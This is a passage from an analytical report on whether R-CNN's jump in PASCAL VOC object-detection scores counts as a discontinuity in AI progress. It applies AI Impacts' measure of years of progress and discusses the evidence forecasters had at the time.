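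Simple Copy-Paste, a Google method published in 2021, reached 89.3% on VOC 2007. It creates extra training images by cutting objects out of one photograph and pasting them into another, and its detector was also trained on COCO before VOC. The score was 3.7 points higher than ResNet's from about five years earlier. R-CNN's score had risen almost three times as much in the five months between its first two versions.

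### How close is the ceiling?

A perfect detector would score 100% only if the annotations were perfect and every object were recognisable. Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, estimated a more realistic limit. They assumed a detector that placed every box perfectly and could err only in naming the object, then calculated its AP from the accuracy of a strong image classifier. This gave 91.6% for VOC 2007, which is the same at any IoU threshold because the boxes are exact.

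Simple Copy-Paste came within 2.3 points of that estimate. A better classifier would raise Borji and Iranmanesh's number, so it is not a hard limit. In the follow-up study, *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020), the best detector beat the estimated upper bound in five categories of a fashion photograph dataset, including tunics and blouses. On VOC the bound stayed above the best detector in every class, though FCOS, a single-pass detector, came close to it at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

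Detectors had much more room to improve at placing boxes accurately. When Borji and Iranmanesh averaged AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the best detector they tested on VOC scored 47.9%, barely half the estimated limit. A detector can therefore score near the top of the standard VOC scale even if many of its boxes are only roughly placed.

### What researchers use VOC for now

Researchers still use VOC for harder versions of the original task. In weakly supervised detection, the training labels name the objects in each image but give no boxes. Papers With Code 2's *Object Detection on PASCAL VOC 2012 test* lists a method of this kind from February 2024 at 70.2%, compared with the 53.3% that R-CNN achieved on the same test set after training with boxes. The newer method used Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects. In few-shot detection, researchers hold back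 some of the twenty classes and then provide only a few examples of each. Wizwand's *pascal voc* lists a result of 63.7% for one such split.

Researchers also use the photographs to test classification and segmentation. Wizwand lists a classification score of 97.3% on VOC 2007, which leaves little room for improvement. For segmentation on VOC 2012, Codesota lists DINOv3, a general vision model from August 2025, at 86.6%, only 0.4 points above its 2023 predecessor.

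*Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) describes a shift in detection research from a fixed list of classes towards systems that find every object in a scene, including kinds absent from their training labels. The standard VOC score cannot measure this ability because it covers only twenty classes.

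## Was the jump a discontinuity?

The best published score on VOC 2010 rose from SegDPM's 40.4% in June 2013 to R-CNN's 53.7% a year later. Many forecasters predict AI capabilities by extending trend lines, and a line through the earlier VOC scores would not have predicted this 13-point gain. If capabilities often leap past their trend like this, extending trend lines gives less warning than it seems to. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) argues that advanced AI would be more likely to shift power, surprise people and cause harm if it arrived in a large leap. If such leaps are likely, researchers would do better to study how to prepare and what warning to expect than to estimate when current trends will reach human level.

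### What forecasters had seen by 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at how smoothly algorithms had improved in logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. She concluded that improvements were mostly incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

Grace last modified the report on 9 December 2013, four weeks after R-CNN's first version appeared, but her charts of VOC detection stop at 2012. One shows scores on the VOC 2009 images, and the other shows the best AP for each class. Her only comment on the trend is that progress was slow in 2011, when some scores fell. The charts cover only the slow period, so they provide no evidence about later progress.

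She did record signs that vision might be different. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of CNNs, wrote in a 2013 email that Hinton's team had "stunned" the field by reaching 15% error on ImageNet when everyone else had 25%. He credited an old method, a very efficient implementation on graphics processors and eight months of trying tricks. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that vision software usually reached a plateau well below human ability, after which further gains were slow and difficult, but he allowed for startling exceptions such as Hinton's success "at Pascal VOC". He almost certainly meant ImageNet, but within a year or so the remark would have fit R-CNN's result on VOC.

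In her conclusions, Grace lists chess, Go and factoring as areas where progress was fairly consistent over a few years. On machine learning, she reports only that gains in percentage accuracy were diminishing steeply in many areas. Little of the evidence for her general finding therefore comes from vision. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the finding but warns that the figures were not updated after 2013 and that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

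### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts expresses a jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Suppose a trend starts at $y_0$ in year $t_0$ and stands at $y_1$ in year $t_1$, and a new result then takes it to $y_2$ in year $t_2$. The size of the discontinuity is

$$D = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1), \qquad r = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{t_1 - t_0}$$

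where $r$ is the average yearly progress before the jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year, stands at 600, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of earlier progress. Five years really passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

A jump of more than ten years counts as substantial, and one of more than a hundred as large. Because the measure subtracts the time that passed, a technology can stall for decades and then catch up with its old trend without counting as a discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to be a real departure from it.

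The group applied the method to AlexNet, as Krizhevsky's 2012 network became known. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, lists the winning ImageNet error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. The error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead of the trend.

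AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives 3 years, but AI Impacts prefers two other scales. Going from 50% to 49% error is probably much easier than halving an error rate of 2%, so equal steps in percentage points do not represent equal progress. AlexNet's gain equals 4 years of progress on the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years on its inverse (1 divided by the error rate), so all three figures are below ten years. There were only two earlier contests, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

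AI Impacts does not appear to have assessed VOC. Of the 21 areas covered by its published case studies, which include bridge spans and explosives, only ImageNet and chess are about AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) confirms that the group investigated two AI-related trends and found no substantial discontinuity in either. Eckersley and Nasser, who built an AI progress tracker at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, came across the VOC detection scores, but their program skipped them when importing data.

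### The calculation for VOC

The figures in this part were calculated for this report by applying AI Impacts' method to the scores in *Detection datasets results*, which gives the year and conference for most entries.

On VOC 2010, the best score listed for 2010 is 36.8%. SegDPM reached 40.4% in 2013, a gain of 3.6 points in three years, or 1.2 points a year. At that rate, R-CNN's 13.3-point gain over SegDPM would have taken 11.1 years. Subtracting the year between the two results leaves 10.1 years, just over the threshold.

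For the logarithmic scale, the nearest thing to an error rate is 100 minus mAP, which is the distance from a perfect score and not a share of wrong boxes. It fell from 63.2 to 59.6 over the three years, then to 46.3 with R-CNN:

$$D = 3 \times \frac{\ln(59.6/46.3)}{\ln(63.2/59.6)} - 1 = 3 \times \frac{0.253}{0.0586} - 1 \approx 11.9 \text{ years}$$

VOC 2007 has more scores and a slightly longer record, from a June 2010 conference to a December 2013 one. Over that time the best score rose from 29.6% to 41.7%, and R-CNN then raised it to 58.5%. The table shows the size of the jump in years under each choice.

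| Earlier trend | Points | Log error | Inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2010, from 36.8% | 10.1 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| VOC 2007, from 29.6% | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| VOC 2007, from 34.3% | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

The trends on the two test sets differ mainly because they start from detectors of different strength. The 36.8% on VOC 2010 came from the winner of that year's contest. The 29.6% on VOC 2007 came from a weaker detector, so progress over the next three years looks faster than it was. A detector of the same kind as the 2010 winner scored 34.3% on VOC 2007, though in a paper from 2011. The last row dates that score to 2010, which is probably closer to the truth. This narrows the gap between the test sets but does not close it.

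These figures count whole calendar years. Dating the conferences to the month instead changes them by about a year to a year and a half, which moves two of them across the threshold. On VOC 2010, the jump measured in points falls from 10.1 years to 9.2, and in the last row, the inverse-error figure rises from 9.8 years to 11.2.

Errors in the list matter as much. It includes a 2012 score of 43.7% on VOC 2007, higher than any score in the comparisons that Girshick's and Zou's teams published. If that score is correct, the discontinuity on VOC 2007 almost disappears. The list also attributes both 29.0% and 35.4% to the 2010 paper on DPMs. The higher score probably comes from later code, and using it as the starting point would raise the jump, measured in points, to 7.0 years of progress at the earlier rate.

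The best detection entry in the 2012 contest averaged 40.9%, according to Everingham and colleagues, so systems had reached roughly SegDPM's level a year before SegDPM. The contest used the VOC 2012 test set rather than VOC 2010, but R-CNN's scores on the two sets differ by only 0.4 points, so a rough comparison is reasonable. The best contest result rose from 36.8% in 2010 to 40.9% in 2012, or about 2 points a year. At that rate, reaching R-CNN's 53.3% on VOC 2012 would have taken about 6 years from 2012, 4 more than it did.

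A plateau before a jump can make the measured discontinuity smaller, even though it makes the jump more striking to an observer. Girshick and colleagues wrote in the first version of the R-CNN paper that systems in 2012 did no better than those of 2011. If systems had already reached 40.9% in 2011, the same calculation would give a discontinuity of about zero, because the earlier rate of progress would be higher and three years would have passed.

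The size of the jump also depends on whether R-CNN's two versions count as one result or two. If they are treated as separate points on VOC 2010 and dated to the month, the first step, to 43.5%, is worth about 2 years of earlier progress, and the second, to 53.7%, is worth a little over 4. Publishing an intermediate draft can therefore split a jump into steps that fall below the threshold.

Most of these estimates are between 3 and 10 years. Only the VOC 2010 list puts the jump above 10 years on all three scales, and only with whole-year dates. Even that discontinuity would not be robust, because the earlier trend is a line through only two record scores. R-CNN was probably several years ahead of the trend, a jump comparable to AlexNet's or somewhat larger.

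### The case for calling it a leap

The ten-year threshold is a convention, and a jump well short of it would still have made predictions based on VOC scores in 2013 badly wrong. R-CNN added 16.8 points on VOC 2007. Groups had already competed on this benchmark for years, and their largest gain from one year to the next had been 6.4 points, from 2010 to 2011, excluding the doubtful 43.7%.

The comparison with SegDPM may also understate the advance. SegDPM rescored its boxes using context from the rest of the image, while R-CNN scored each box separately. Girshick and colleagues argued that context helps every method and left it out of the comparison in the first version of their paper. Without context, SegDPM scored 36.6%, which is 17.1 points below the final R-CNN. Nobody knows how much context would have added to R-CNN, whose input already included a little of each box's surroundings, so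 the fair figure for its lead is between 13 and 17 points.

Progress also stayed fast afterwards. The best score on VOC 2007 rose from 58.5% to 85.6% in about 20 months, or roughly 16 points a year, compared with about 4 a year from 2010 to 2013. Some of this gain came from adding COCO's boxes to the training data. Grace found in 2020 that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to accompany discontinuities. Of the 38 trends her group studied, 15 had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For VOC, the change in rate is much easier to establish than the size of the jump, because it doesn't depend on picking the right score from 2010.

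In the three years before R-CNN, the best scores rose by 3.6 points on VOC 2010 and 12.1 points on VOC 2007. That was slow progress, but a popular version of this view, Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, goes too far in describing object detection accuracy as rising "after years of nothing".

### The case against

R-CNN combined existing parts that a forecaster could have followed separately: region proposals, the network and labelled photographs from ImageNet, and graphics processors fast enough for training. Much of its gain came from bringing outside data and computing power to a benchmark that had been using little of either, so it is weak evidence that one new idea can suddenly transform a field. The cause of the gain matters less if the question is only whether capabilities can improve quickly.

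AlexNet's result in October 2012 was also a warning, thirteen months before the first R-CNN score. Only forecasters who followed computer vision beyond VOC would have seen it, and they had a year to consider what would happen when someone applied the network to detection.

AlexNet's ImageNet result was a less useful warning than it looks in hindsight. Experts disagreed about whether it would carry over to VOC, and it was a poor guide to the size of the gain. AlexNet cut the ImageNet error rate by 36%, but the first version of R-CNN closed only 5% of the gap to a perfect score on VOC 2010, and the conference version closed 22%. A forecaster who had assumed the same 36% reduction on VOC would have predicted a score of about 62%, which was 8 points too high. One who had extended the old VOC trend would have been about 12 points too low.

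### Did the new method start out behind?

Forecasters who expect gradual progress often argue that a new method starts out worse than the old one and improves for some time before overtaking it, so anyone tracking both can see the change coming. The first powered aeroplanes fit this pattern. Grace points out that aeroplanes could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly far enough, although their speed had been improving for years.

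CNNs also partly fit an account of gradual progress. According to Girshick and colleagues, researchers had used them as detectors for at least two decades, mostly on narrow tasks such as finding faces or pedestrians. On VOC, Szegedy's detector scored below the DPM, and Regionlets did slightly worse with CNN features alone than with hand-designed ones.

Szegedy's and Zou's weak results show that CNNs did not automatically beat older detectors, but they came too late to serve as the early warning that the gradualist argument needs. Szegedy's work was concurrent with R-CNN, and Zou's paper already lists R-CNN's score. R-CNN's first public version beat the record even without fine-tuning, reaching 43.4% on VOC 2007, compared with 41.7% for Regionlets. The years when CNNs lagged behind were on other tasks, so there was no rising trend in CNN scores on VOC to extrapolate from.

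### Do researchers' incentives smooth the curve?

Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that once a new idea beats the record, researchers have little reason to push it further before publishing. His example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. The paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%, although removing the technique from later networks would make them much worse. If he is right, a smooth curve can hide large advances, and progress might be less smooth if researchers had different incentives.

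The VOC contests before 2013 fit this account, since entrants did well by improving slightly on the previous winner. If that caution slowed the yearly gains, it also made R-CNN's jump look larger when measured in years of earlier progress. The first R-CNN paper fits less well, because R-CNN had already beaten the VOC 2010 record when the paper was released and gained another 10.2 points before the conference. Greenblatt allows for exceptions when it is easy to beat the record by a wide margin, and gives ResNet as an example. R-CNN looks like another, because simple steps such as padding each box and correcting its edges still added several points.

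One reply to Greenblatt suggests that the first innovations in a technology tend to bring larger jumps than later ones, just as the first aeroplanes were a bigger advance than the yearly improvements to airliners. The scores on VOC 2007 fit that pattern, with R-CNN's large jump coming first and gains slowing sharply after ResNet. Gains slowed partly because scores had less room left to rise.
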